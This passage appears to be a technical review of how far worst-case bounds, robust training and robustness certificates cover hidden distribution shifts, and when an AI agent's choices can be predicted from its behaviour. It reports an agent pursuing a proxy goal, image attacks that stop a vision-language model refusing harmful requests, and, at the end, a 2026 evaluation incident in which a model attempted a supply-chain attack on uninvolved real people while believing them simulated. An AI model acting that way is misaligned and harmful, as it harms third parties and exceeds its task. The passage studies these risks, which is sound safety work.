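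Subbaswamy and colleagues tried this on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data came from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, with 10,000 patients held out for the evaluation. Doctors ordered a particular laboratory test for 11% of patients there and 23% at a second hospital with similar patients. The researchers held the patients' demographics and disease status fixed and let test ordering change. The worst 39% subsample had a 23% ordering rate, so they expected accuracy at the second hospital to be no lower than in that subsample, and it was roughly equal. This is encouraging, but they checked only one other hospital and used its ordering rate to pick the 39%.

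An ordinary joint or covariate uncertainty set could not have isolated the effect of moving to a hospital with the same patients but different habits. When the researchers let all the inputs shift, the worst case had a very different age distribution, so the patients were no longer the same.

The framework can also bound hidden shifts by fixing X and letting Y change. The worst-case error at each input is then e(x)/s, capped at 100%. With s = 1/3, this gives 30% for the advice model, the same as Γ-biased sampling with Γ = 3. At a source error of 40%, it gives 100% rather than the 80% from Γ-biased sampling, because the framework sets no lower limit on the weights.

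The choice of s can go wrong without the user noticing. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) constructs an example in which doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. For any subsample smaller than 27%, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. A user who asks for the worst 20% gets a result for such a hospital, with no warning that it does so.

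Thams and colleagues instead let the user specify the change as a formula with a few parameters. For a yes-or-no variable, the new log-odds are the old ones plus a shift δ, which may depend on other variables. If the same δ applies to everyone and lies between −2 and 2, the testing rate can range from 5% to 73% for healthy patients and from 27% to 95% for sick ones. A shift of 2 multiplies the odds by 7.4, so people can debate whether it is plausible, much as they do with Γ.

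Finding the worst δ exactly is generally intractable, so Thams and colleagues approximate the loss near δ = 0 by a quadratic function. They tested this on a classifier that guesses gender from artificial images of faces, where 31 parameters controlled the correlations between attributes such as baldness and lipstick. Across 100 simulations, the shifts they found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. Searching with importance weights found shifts that lowered it only to 88.9%, and took about 200 times as long. Because the quadratic is only an approximation, the true worst-case accuracy may be lower still.

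The method also requires data on the variables that shift, so it cannot include a change in the unmentioned medicine. Thams and colleagues warn that the worst case will be too optimistic if the specified shifts leave out important real ones.

### How robust training has performed

If hidden shifts are common, training against a worst case ought to help. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on five datasets of census and traffic records. The tasks included predicting a person's income in one US state with a model trained in another, and predicting the length of taxi rides in a new city. The study compared 22 methods, including chi-square, CVaR and group DRO, in more than 86,000 configurations.

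Conditional shift accounted for most of the fall in accuracy in 80% or 87% (the paper gives both figures) of the 169 source-target pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. DRO users hope to guard against such shifts, yet the DRO methods did well in only three of the seven main settings, and their results varied widely with the configuration. They improved notably when the researchers used labelled target data to choose the configuration, which suggests that a suitable uncertainty set was often available but could not be identified from source data. The comparison was not entirely even, because the DRO methods trained small neural networks while the strongest competitors were ensembles of decision trees.

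Adding the hidden variable worked better in one case. A model trained on Californian incomes lost about 10 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues guessed that language mattered and added census data on English proficiency to the inputs, which cut the loss to about 2 points. The same variable brought no significant gain in South Dakota, presumably because language was not what had changed there.

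Robust training also did poorly in later tests. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 tasks, such as predicting hospital readmission and voting. Robust methods narrowed the gap between source and target accuracy, but they tended to do so by lowering source accuracy rather than raising target accuracy. The size of the gap was related to changes in how common each label was, but had no clear link to conditional shift. The two studies therefore reached different conclusions about what causes the losses, which may reflect their choice of datasets, but robust training did not reliably prevent the losses in either study.

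In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 7,650 pairs of US states and 22 algorithms, five of them DRO methods. Their own method writes each record out as text, converts the text to numbers with a language model, and trains a small network on those numbers. Fine-tuning this network on 32 labelled target cases raised its macro F1 score (which averages performance over the two classes) for predicting public health insurance by 1.2 points on average, and by 5.4 points in the 500 pairs with the strongest conditional shifts. Choosing the settings required another 32 labelled target cases, for a total of 64.

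The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) expands the study to eight datasets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Robust methods performed no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the tuning procedure made more difference than the ambiguity set or its radius. Hongseok Namkoong, one of the researchers, has helped develop DRO methods, which makes the negative result more credible.

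These results count against DRO as a general way to train models on tabular data, but they are much weaker evidence about worst-case bounds. DRO aims for good performance in the worst distribution of a set, while the benchmarks measure accuracy on the targets that are available. A robust model can achieve that aim and still be less accurate than an ordinary model on every available target. To test a bound, researchers would need to check how often the target loss stayed below the calculated worst case, as Subbaswamy and colleagues did for one hospital.

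### Robust preference training for language models

For language models, recent work has applied DRO to direct preference optimization (DPO), a way to train a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a judge preferred. The loss for a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻ is

−log S( β · [ log π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x) ] ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed reference model, β is a scale factor, and S is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference, by more than that of the rejected one. Robust versions minimize the worst average loss over an ambiguity set instead of the average over the training pairs.

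*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) develops two robust versions of DPO, one using a Wasserstein ball and the other a KL ball. Ordinary DPO got worse when the preferences used for evaluation differed from those used in training, and both robust versions did better. Robustness may require more data. For a simple class of models, the paper proves that the error in the learned parameters shrinks with the fourth root of the number of preference pairs, so halving the error takes 16 times as many pairs, compared with four times at the usual square-root rate.

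*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) comes closest to a sensitivity analysis. Developers choose the prompts and generate the responses, so they have a fair idea of how those could change. People's preferences are uncertain even with more data. The method therefore keeps prompts and responses fixed and allows only the preference between two given responses to shift. If X is the prompt with its two responses and Y is the judge's choice, the method limits how much Y given X can shift, as Γ does in Sahoo and colleagues' work.

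*TPO* (2026), by contrast, covers shifts in groups of people, prompts and preferences at once. It reports results better than or competitive with those of ordinary DPO and earlier robust versions of DPO across several kinds of shift.

The reported gains look better than those on tabular data, but they come from the papers that introduced the methods, while the tabular studies mostly compared methods developed by others. The tests in the first paper also changed the preferences, the kind of shift its methods guard against. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* lists further concerns: preference labels can be systematically wrong, the transport cost in a Wasserstein ball may not match what people consider similar, and extra caution can lower average usefulness.

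### Are worst cases too pessimistic?

Critics of DRO often object that its worst cases are too extreme to be useful. Thams and colleagues write that joint sets may be overly conservative, and the hospital that tests only healthy patients shows how strange a worst case can be. In their experiment with faces, they drew 400 random shifts of the same size as one of the harmful shifts they had found, and all 400 did less damage. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler's 680 replications also suggest that worst cases are unusual, since accidental differences between sites mostly cancelled out.

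One reply is that the pessimism comes from the set, which the analyst can change. The analyst can correct for recorded inputs first, fix the parts of the system that will stay the same, or limit an average rather than a maximum. Each of these removes implausible targets and leaves a valid worst case over the rest. When confounding is strong, Tan's model gives ranges too wide to use. For this case, Bertsimas and colleagues assume that treated people's outcomes without treatment would have been spread out in much the same way as their outcomes with it, only higher or lower. This assumption suits treatments whose effect varies little between people.

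But each restriction is another assumption, and a set that leaves out the real target gives no protection. Real shifts are also not always mild. The sepsis model's accuracy at the second hospital was about as low as the estimated worst case, although nobody had picked that hospital to make the model fail. Random shifts are a poor guide to what happens under attack, because attackers choose inputs that make the model fail.

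The objection is stronger against training than against evaluation. A model trained for an implausible target is less accurate under ordinary conditions, and the tabular benchmarks suggest that it often gains little in return. Bounding a fixed model's behaviour does not reduce its accuracy, and an analyst can report the radius at which the conclusion fails without claiming that the worst case is likely. However, a loose bound may make a good model look unsafe, so that a hospital delays using it or pays for target labels it did not need.

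## Can certified robustness cover a variable that is not in the input?

A robustness certificate is a proof that a model's output, or its accuracy, survives every change up to a stated size. Researchers developed certificates mainly against attackers who alter an input slightly to make a model fail. The proof holds whatever causes the change, so it also covers a hidden variable whose only effect is to change the input within that limit. It does not cover a hidden variable that changes the right answer but not the input.

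### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is the certification method that scales best to large networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the guarantee that most later work uses. To classify an image x, the method runs the model f on many copies of x, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value, and returns the most common answer. A small change to x may flip f's answer on x itself, but it barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change how often f gives each answer by much.

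Suppose there are two classes, and f gives the majority answer on a share p of the copies. Nobody knows where in the cloud the other answers lie, so the proof assumes the most harmful arrangement. If an attacker moves the image by δ, the copies that become relatively more common are those furthest in the direction of δ. The worst possible f therefore gives the other answer to everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. This boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. After the move, the majority answer's share is at least

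Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the move. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. A move of 0.3 could lower the majority's share from 90% to 75%, and a move of 0.64 could lower it to 50%. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius is valid if p is the only thing known about f.

The smoothing argument resembles Tan's marginal sensitivity model in that both worst cases pair the bad outcomes with the largest density ratios. In Tan's model, the analyst knows which cases turned out badly but not their density ratios, while in smoothing the analyst knows the exact density ratio between the two clouds but not where the wrong answers are.

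Estimating p takes many runs of the model. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 15 seconds for a small CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. The number of copies also limits the certified radius. Even if the model gives every copy the same answer, the radius certified with 99.9% confidence is at most 1.5σ for 100 copies and 3.8σ for 100,000.

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, a smoothed classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 67% classified 49% of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%. A radius of 1 covers a change to one pixel by its full range of 255 levels, or to 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

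A certificate does not show that the answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a classifier that gives the same answer for every input would be certified everywhere. A wrong answer can have a large certified radius, and so can an image that an attacker has already altered. Researchers avoid this problem in experiments by counting only correct answers, but someone using the model on new cases usually doesn't have the labels needed to do that.

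Cullen and colleagues also compare the trade-offs of the main methods. Interval bound propagation tracks the range of values each layer of a network could produce, which avoids sampling error but takes too much time and memory for complex models. Methods that limit how steeply a network's output can change may be ten times as fast as smoothing, but they work with fewer kinds of network and often certify smaller radii.

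### What recent work adds for language models

Text has no obvious equivalent of bell-curve noise, and a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, solve the phrasing problem by having another language model sort the answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless, before the vote. They leave the problem of adding noise to text open, and add noise only to the image that accompanies a prompt. They tested LLaVA 1.6, an open model, on harmful requests paired with images that an attacker might alter to stop the model from refusing. Using 100 noisy copies instead of 1,000 reduced the certified radius to about 60% of its size and the calculation time from 38 seconds to 2.8. One of the requests they plotted got no certificate because the model mostly complied with it.

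The sorting model also makes mistakes. Seferis and colleagues prove that the radius remains valid as long as the sorting model's error rate is below one half, but the proof assumes the same error rate for both classes. If the sorting model misses 30% of harmful responses and never flags a harmless one, and only 40% of the responses are harmless, it will count 58% as harmless. The method could then certify a refusal where the model usually complies.

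*CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to text by replacing words with synonyms. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies that a model will keep its performance on all but a stated share of a prompt's variants. Without extra training, models could be certified on some tasks, but only to a limited extent. Both methods could cover a hidden variable that affects wording, if its effect stays within the variants they consider. Neither helps when a patient leaves out the name of a medicine, because the name may change the right advice.

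Other certificates for language models cover average behaviour over prompts. *Lumos* (2025) draws random prompts from a user-specified distribution, counts the acceptable responses and calculates a confidence interval. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the average loss of a model that checks another model's responses. This bound holds only if the prompt distribution, the generating model and its settings stay the same after certification. The prompts can include attacks, but only if the certification sample is drawn from the same mix. Both certificates account for sampling error but assume that the shift a hidden variable would cause does not occur.

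*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) does allow the distribution to change. It studies in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and bounds the worst loss over every distribution of tasks within a Wasserstein ball. The largest shift a model can tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity, and the number of extra examples needed grows with the square of the shift. But the proof covers only transformers with linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention that ordinary language models don't use, so it gives no certificate for a deployed model.

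### Certificates for a whole population

A guarantee for one image does not limit the error rate in a new population, where some images may change a lot and others hardly at all. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) limits the average change across images instead. Its model classifies one random variant of each input. If the target images have moved by at most ε on average, accuracy changes by at most ψ(ε).

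The function ψ comes from comparing the clouds of random variants around two images. If the clouds overlap by 90%, the model's chance of being right can differ by at most 10 percentage points between the images. Averaging over all the images then gives the bound for the population. For bell-curve noise,

ψ(ε) = 2Φ( ε/(2σ) ) − 1.

An average move of one tenth of σ can lower accuracy by at most 4 points, and an average move of σ by at most 38.

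Some changes cause no loss, whatever their size. If the model first rotates all the colours in an image by a random angle, earlier rotations don't affect the distribution of the resulting images. On CIFAR-10, this gave a certified accuracy of 87.9% under any shift in hue. A similar method, which keeps one of the red, green and blue channels at random, gave 87.1% when each channel could be scaled by any factor. Calculating a certificate for the whole distribution took about 25 seconds with 100,000 samples, slightly longer than Cohen and colleagues needed for one image.

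Kumar and colleagues call these changes covariate shifts, but they assume more than a fixed distribution of Y at each X. They also require each altered image to keep its original label, so a photograph of a truck is still labelled a truck however its colours change. They define the distance between two cases with different labels as infinite.

### Why the same messages can defeat the certificate

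In the advice example, the messages and the model's advice stay the same, but the error rate doubles from 10% to 20%. The distance between the inputs is zero, so a certificate of any radius holds for every message despite the extra errors. Kumar and colleagues use a distance that does not allow a case to change its label. Because the label "usual advice is wrong" has become more common, the two populations are infinitely far apart under this distance, and their theorem gives no bound.

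The main theorem of *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026), which appears to offer a more general guarantee, is false. It assumes covariate shift and limits the rise in loss to the distance the inputs move, multiplied by how steeply the loss can change with the model's input. The proof compares the loss at two inputs but uses the first input's distribution of outcomes for both, so it does not account for the possibility that the right answer differs between them.

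Suppose a model always answers 0, but the right answer is 0 for inputs below one half and 1 for inputs above. In the source, 99% of inputs lie just below one half and 1% just above, and in the target all of them lie just above. The model's output never changes, so the theorem implies an error rate of at most 1% in the target, but the true rate is 100%. Gokavarapu and colleagues are still right that if the distribution of Y at each X can change, the error rate can go from 0 to 100% however little the inputs move.

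Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, avoid the mistake with a separate term for outcomes. They match source inputs to nearby target inputs and measure two averages: the distance between matched inputs, S_X, and the distance between their outcome distributions, S_Y. Their argument gives

target loss ≤ source loss + L_X · S_X + L_Y · S_Y,

where L_X and L_Y limit how steeply the loss can change with the input and the outcome. In the advice example, S_X is zero and S_Y is 0.1, so the bound is 10% + 10% = 20%, the true error rate. The matching also works when the target contains inputs that the source lacks. But estimating S_Y requires labelled target cases. Without them, a limit on S_Y is a sensitivity parameter that someone has to choose.

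*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) does something similar for prediction sets. It bounds their loss of coverage by the sizes of the covariate and concept shifts, and trains the model to be less sensitive to both. Training can't reduce the shifts, so a guarantee for an unlabelled target still needs an assumed limit on the concept shift, which can't be measured without labels.

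### Hidden causes that act through the input

An input certificate works well for lighting, even if the time of day is missing from every record. The time of day affects an image classifier only through the pixels, and it does not change whether the object in the image is a truck. If the change in the pixels stays within the certified set, the guarantee holds, even if nobody knows how common dusk is in either population or has tested any images taken at dusk. Sensitivity analysis with Γ, by contrast, cannot cover a kind of lighting that is absent from the source.

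The same reasoning applies to variables that the model can see but its evaluators did not record. In Gourabathina and colleagues' experiment, a patient's tone changed the models' medical advice. A certificate covering every rewrite of a message in another tone would rule this out, even if the hospital never logged tone. Current text certificates cover much smaller sets of changes, such as synonym swaps. Covering the shift from testing to real use would be harder still, since length, subject and the tools available to the model may all change.

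These guarantees require that the hidden variable act only through the certified changes and that the right answer stay the same. Darkness violates both conditions if it also changes how drivers behave and the model has to predict their behaviour. Robustness can also remove useful information. A model that gives the same answer under every shift in hue cannot use hue to tell a ripe tomato from an unripe one. The classes in CIFAR-10, such as trucks and frogs, depend much less on colour, which helps to explain the high certified accuracy.

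### Certificates that include the labels

Some certificates do reach hidden shifts, because they limit changes in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, measure these changes by the Hellinger distance,

H(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ (√P(x, y) − √Q(x, y))² ),

which runs from 0 for identical populations to 1 for populations with no cases in common. If the distance is at most ρ and the source error rate is e, the target error rate is at most

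e + 2√( a(1 − a) · e(1 − e) ) + a(1 − 2e), with a = ρ²(2 − ρ²),

provided that ρ² is no larger than 1 − √e. The calculation needs no access to the model's internals. Weber and colleagues applied a version that allows for sampling error to an ImageNet classifier and to BERT on restaurant and shop reviews. They also generated 100,000 random changes in how common the classes were, and the measured errors stayed within the bounds, mostly with plenty of room.

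For the advice model, any shift that raises the error rate from 10% to 20% has a Hellinger distance of at least 0.10, and at ρ = 0.10 the bound on the error rate is 20%. But an analyst who knew only that use of the medicine might rise from 20% to 60% would have to set ρ to 0.30, which gives a bound of 46%. With the same information, Γ-biased sampling gives a bound of 30%.

The Hellinger distance has an advantage when the target includes a kind of case that the source lacks. Suppose that 10% of target patients take a medicine released after the test, and everyone else resembles the source patients. No finite limit on the density ratio of U covers this shift, but a Hellinger distance of 0.23 does. The resulting bound on the error rate is 36%, although the actual rate could be at most 19%. At ρ = 0.10, a behaviour that never occurs in the source can still occur in up to 2% of target cases.

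ρ is hard to choose. Weber and colleagues describe estimating the Hellinger distance from data as largely an open problem, even for inputs alone, and the joint distance also depends on labels that nobody has collected. Like other limits on the joint distribution, ρ must also cover changes in recorded variables. For example, a rise in the share of long messages from 20% to 50% produces a Hellinger distance of 0.23 on its own.

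| Method | Assumption about the target | What it bounds | Covers a rise from 10% to 20% on the same messages? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Each input moves by less than R | Changes in one answer | No | 100,000 model runs per input |
| Kumar and colleagues | Inputs move by at most ε on average and keep their labels | Loss of accuracy | No | One model run per test case |
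| Weber and colleagues | Joint distribution moves by at most ρ | Error rate | Yes, if ρ is at least 0.10 | One model run per test case |
| Γ-biased sampling | At the same recorded input, no outcome becomes more than Γ times as common or as rare | Error rate | Yes, if Γ is at least 2 | One model run per test case, plus a model of the losses |

An analyst can combine an input certificate with a sensitivity analysis. The CIFAR-10 classifier's certified accuracy of 87.9% limits its error rate to 12.1% under any shift in hue. If hidden causes could also make errors up to 1.5 times as common among the recoloured images, the limit would rise to 18.2%. The factor of 1.5 still has to be justified separately, because the certificate covers only the shift in hue.

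## Can an AI agent's choices in a new environment be bounded?

The bounds so far limit how often a model is wrong. For an AI agent, a system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, we may also want to know which actions it will choose when its environment changes. A hospital, for example, might want a guarantee that an agent will never give a certain treatment to a new group of patients. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out when someone who knows the agent only from its past behaviour can give such a guarantee. The paper's main assumption is that the agent is competent, meaning that it picks the action with the highest expected value according to its own model of the world.

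### Knowing an agent only by its behaviour

The world model is a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes, whether observed or unobserved. An intervention replaces one of these equations and leaves the others unchanged. Let d be the agent's decision, C the information it has when deciding, and Y the outcome it tries to maximize, on a scale from 0 to 1. Bellot and colleagues call any probability that follows from the agent's world model a belief. They claim only that the agent acts as if it had such a model, not that its software contains one.

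The observer cannot see the world model, but has data from the training environment on what happens after each decision. Grounding connects the two. An agent is grounded in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of every decision there are correct:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every d,

where V stands for all the recorded variables, P̂ for the agent's beliefs and P for the real frequencies. This is plausible for an agent that learned by trial and error in that environment. It requires nothing of the agent's beliefs about other environments.

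The observer compares two decisions in the new environment by the preference gap:

Δ(d over d*) = Ê[Y | d, c] − Ê[Y | d*, c].

Both averages come from the agent's world model after the change, so the agent prefers d if the gap is positive. Many world models can fit the same training data, each with its own gap. If even the smallest of these gaps is above zero, the agent will not choose d*. An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability is enough for safety when the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

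The theorems assume that the agent knows about the change. An agent that doesn't notice it will respond to each input as before, and only the consequences will differ.

### Two world models for the same patients

In the paper's main example, an agent chooses between treatment 1 and treatment 0. The recorded variable Z is the patient's blood pressure, which has two levels. The unobserved variable U covers everything else that matters, such as fitness and attitudes to health, and divides patients into five equally common types.

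| Type of patient (U) | Blood pressure (Z) | With treatment 1 | With treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Well | Unwell |
| 2 | 0 | Well | Unwell |
| 3 | 0 | Unwell | Well |
| 4 | 1 | Well | Well |
| 5 | 0 | Unwell | Unwell |

Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so a grounded agent chooses treatment 1. Suppose the new patients also take a second drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to Z = 1. Types 1 and 4 already had that blood pressure, so their outcomes stay the same. The other 60% did not, and the data contain no information about their outcomes at Z = 1.

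The value of treatment 1 would be 0.4 if none of that 60% did well on it, and 1.0 if all of them did. The same reasoning puts the value of treatment 0 between 0.2 and 0.8. These are Manski's bounds, applied to an agent's beliefs. The value of treatment 1 minus that of treatment 0 can be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the reverse difference can be as low as 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

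Bellot and colleagues give two sets of equations that each reproduce the whole table. In the first set, the second drug makes treatment 1 work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other set, it makes treatment 1 work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. A grounded agent could have learned either set, and would choose treatment 1 if it had learned the first and treatment 0 if it had learned the other.

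A doctor trying to work out which treatment is better for the new patients would arrive at the same two ranges, because grounding limits the agent's beliefs only as far as the data limit what could be true. The observer can therefore predict the agent's choice only when the doctor could also work out from the training data which treatment to use.

### When the data rule out an action

Theorem 1 of the paper gives the exact condition for interventions that set Z to a known value z. It is easiest to read when the decision affects neither Z nor C. Let q be the share of training cases that already had Z = z, and let a and a* be the average outcomes of d and d* among them. If the agent sees nothing else before deciding, the observer can rule out d* if and only if

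a − a* > (1 − q)/q.

The left side cannot exceed 1, so the observer can't rule anything out unless more than half of the training cases already looked like the new environment. In the medical example, treatment 1 worked for 100% of patients with Z = 1 and treatment 0 worked for 50%, so the observer could rule out treatment 0 only if q were above two thirds, but q is 0.4.

The condition becomes stricter if the agent also sees a context c, such as a symptom:

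a − a* > (1 − q)/P(c, z).

Here P(c, z) is the share of training cases with both the symptom and the required blood pressure, and a and a* are averages among those cases. If q is 80% and half of those patients have the symptom, the success rates must differ by more than 50 percentage points, compared with 25 when the agent sees no symptom. The required difference is larger because the second drug might cause the symptom in patients who didn't have it before, and the data contain no information about them.

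When the condition fails, there are always two world models that fit the data perfectly but lead to different choices, so narrowing the range requires another assumption.

One candidate is a limit on how strongly U affects blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues mention Tan's and Rosenbaum's models as related work but don't use them. Tan's model can be applied here by treating Z = 1 as the treatment, so that Γ limits how far a patient's hidden type can change the odds of having that blood pressure. Suppose, to make the example less extreme, that treatment 1 worked for 90% of patients with Z = 1. With Γ = 2, each of these patients gets a weight between 0.7 and 1.6. Under the second drug, treatment 1 then works for at least 84% of patients and treatment 0 for at most 65%, so the agent will choose treatment 1. This remains true up to a Γ of about 3.9. Both of the paper's world models violate any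 such limit, because U completely determines blood pressure in them.

This Γ is hard to choose because it has to hold in the agent's world model rather than in the world. A cardiologist may know that fitness affects blood pressure only moderately, but an agent could have learned something quite different that fits the same records. Choosing Γ would therefore require evidence about what the agent has learned, which medical knowledge alone does not provide.

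### Weaker and stronger assumptions

The paper recalculates the medical example under less demanding assumptions:

| Assumption | Lowest gap, treatment 1 over 0 | Lowest gap, treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Beliefs wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Agent pursues a proxy goal | −0.64 | −0.82 |

In the second row, the agent is only approximately grounded. For each decision, its beliefs may differ from the real frequencies by up to 0.1 in total variation, so it can misplace up to 10% of cases. Bellot and colleagues found the two figures by drawing random distributions close to the real one and keeping the worst results. Random draws rarely hit the exact extremes, which are −0.6 and −0.9 by direct calculation. The difference is harmless here because the observer can't rule out either treatment with either set of figures. In a closer case, an observer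 whose search missed the extreme could rule out an action that the agent would take.

In the third row, the training process rewards a biological marker Y, but the agent has come to pursue its own measure of health, Y*. Whenever the marker is good, Y* is assumed to be good with a probability of at least 0.9. The lowest gaps are then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82. Raising the probability to 1 gives −0.6 and −0.8. The first gap is still lower than under exact grounding because the assumption covers only cases where the marker is good, and the agent may also value some outcomes where the marker is bad. If nothing links Y* to Y, the gap can be as low as −1. The observer needs to know how the two goals are related only in training, since the bounds already allow for any relationship elsewhere.

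An agent may also maximize only approximately. If it overlooks differences in value smaller than some λ, the observer can rule something out only when the smallest gap exceeds λ, not just zero.

Data from several environments can tighten the observer's limits. Theorem 2 covers an agent that is grounded in several environments, each of which already sets some of the variables that will change. The observer takes the highest lower limit on the value of d and the lowest upper limit on the value of d* from any of these environments. The resulting range is never wider than the range from the original environment alone. The paper gives no numbers for this, but the medical example can be extended. Suppose the new patients will have both their blood pressure and their diet set, and 40% of the original patients already had both. In a second training environment, everyone follows the diet and 80% have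 the required blood pressure. If the success rates among that 80% are again 100% and 50%, the lowest gap for treatment 1 rises from −0.4 to +0.2, and the observer can rule out treatment 0.

Knowing the causal structure can also narrow the range. Bellot and colleagues show that this happens if a recorded variable accounts for the whole hidden link between blood pressure and outcome. A causal diagram contains this kind of information.

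### A change that nobody has specified

So far the observer and the agent both know that the change sets Z to 1. Often they know only that something is different. An agent that moves to another hospital may know that its patients come from a different population, but not how they differ.

Theorem 3 shows that the training data are useless for prediction if the agent knows that the mechanism behind Z has changed but not how. The preference gap can then be anything from −1 to 1. In the medical example, the new mechanism might give every patient the blood pressure they did not have in training. The records have no outcomes for those combinations, so the agent could believe that treatment 1 now works for everybody and treatment 0 for nobody, or the reverse.

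A little information about the target can restore part of the bound. Suppose the agent moves to older patients, of whom 90% have Z = 1, and both the agent and the observer know this figure. For patients with Z = 1, Theorem 4 gives a lowest gap of −0.55 for treatment 1 over treatment 0 and −1 for the reverse. The original data are still informative because 40% of the original population had Z = 1 and at most 10% of the new one lacks it, so at least 30% of the population must be kinds of patient whose outcomes at that blood pressure are on record. If the new share were 60% or less, everyone with Z = 1 could be a kind of patient who used to have Z = 0, and the data would again be uninformative.

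Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that this bound can be loose. A direct calculation gives −0.89 instead of −1 for the second gap. The theorem's formula has a sign error in the paper's main text, so implementations should use the version in the appendix.

### Beliefs about fairness and harm

An observer might also want to know whether an agent regards its own decisions as fair. Under the paper's counterfactual definition, a decision is fair to people in one group if their expected outcome would have been the same had they belonged to another group. The fairness gap is the difference between these two expected outcomes in the agent's world model.

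Suppose that a treatment works for 70% of women with a certain record. The gap depends on how the agent believes those same women would have fared as men. No dataset contains that outcome for anybody, so the belief could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the gap anything from −70 to +30 percentage points. Theorem 5 proves that the range is always exactly 1 wide (100 percentage points) and always includes zero. Behaviour alone can therefore never show that an agent believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are close to fair. An observer can still measure ordinary differences in outcomes between men and women, but can't recover the agent's view of their cause.

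In an appendix, Bellot and colleagues consider direct discrimination, which compares two groups while holding all other recorded variables fixed. They present this as a quantity that behaviour constrains. Their formula does exclude some values, but the range it gives always includes zero and is at least 1 wide, out of a possible 2.

Beliefs about harm are easier to bound. A decision harms a patient if the patient does badly but would have done well under a default decision d₀. The share of such patients lies between

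max{0, E[Y | d₀] − E[Y | d]} and min{E[Y | d₀], 1 − E[Y | d]}.

In the medical example, choosing treatment 0 when treatment 1 is the default harms between 20% and 60% of patients. The true share is the 40% who belong to types 1 and 2. The formula printed in Theorem 6 of the paper is different and wrong, because it gives the range for the share of patients who do well under both decisions. If both decisions work for everyone, it puts the harm at 100%, although nobody is worse off.

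### How well real agents fit the assumptions

Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes a rational and consistent agent, an environment without feedback loops, and unlimited data. The theorems treat a single decision, whereas a coding agent built on a language model takes hundreds of steps, and the result of each becomes part of the input to the next. The theorems also require a list of the relevant variables and a record of the outcome that the agent maximizes, and developers of such agents don't have a complete version of either.

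The observer also needs data on the consequences of every decision, including those the agent rarely takes. This is realistic for two medical treatments if the agent tried both before settling on one. It is much less realistic for dangerous actions, because evaluators try not to let an agent carry out an attack just to record what follows.

An earlier proof by Richens and Everitt, which Bellot and colleagues cite, gives some theoretical support for assuming that an agent has a world model. It shows that an agent which performs well across enough different environments must, in the limit, act according to a causal model of them. But the proof assumes good performance in new environments, which is what a safety evaluation is meant to establish.

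An incident in July 2026 is a troubling counterexample to grounding. During a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replicated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. If that reasoning reflects the beliefs behind its actions, those beliefs were false in the original incident, and an observer who assumed grounding would have been wrong about what the agent expected its attack to do.

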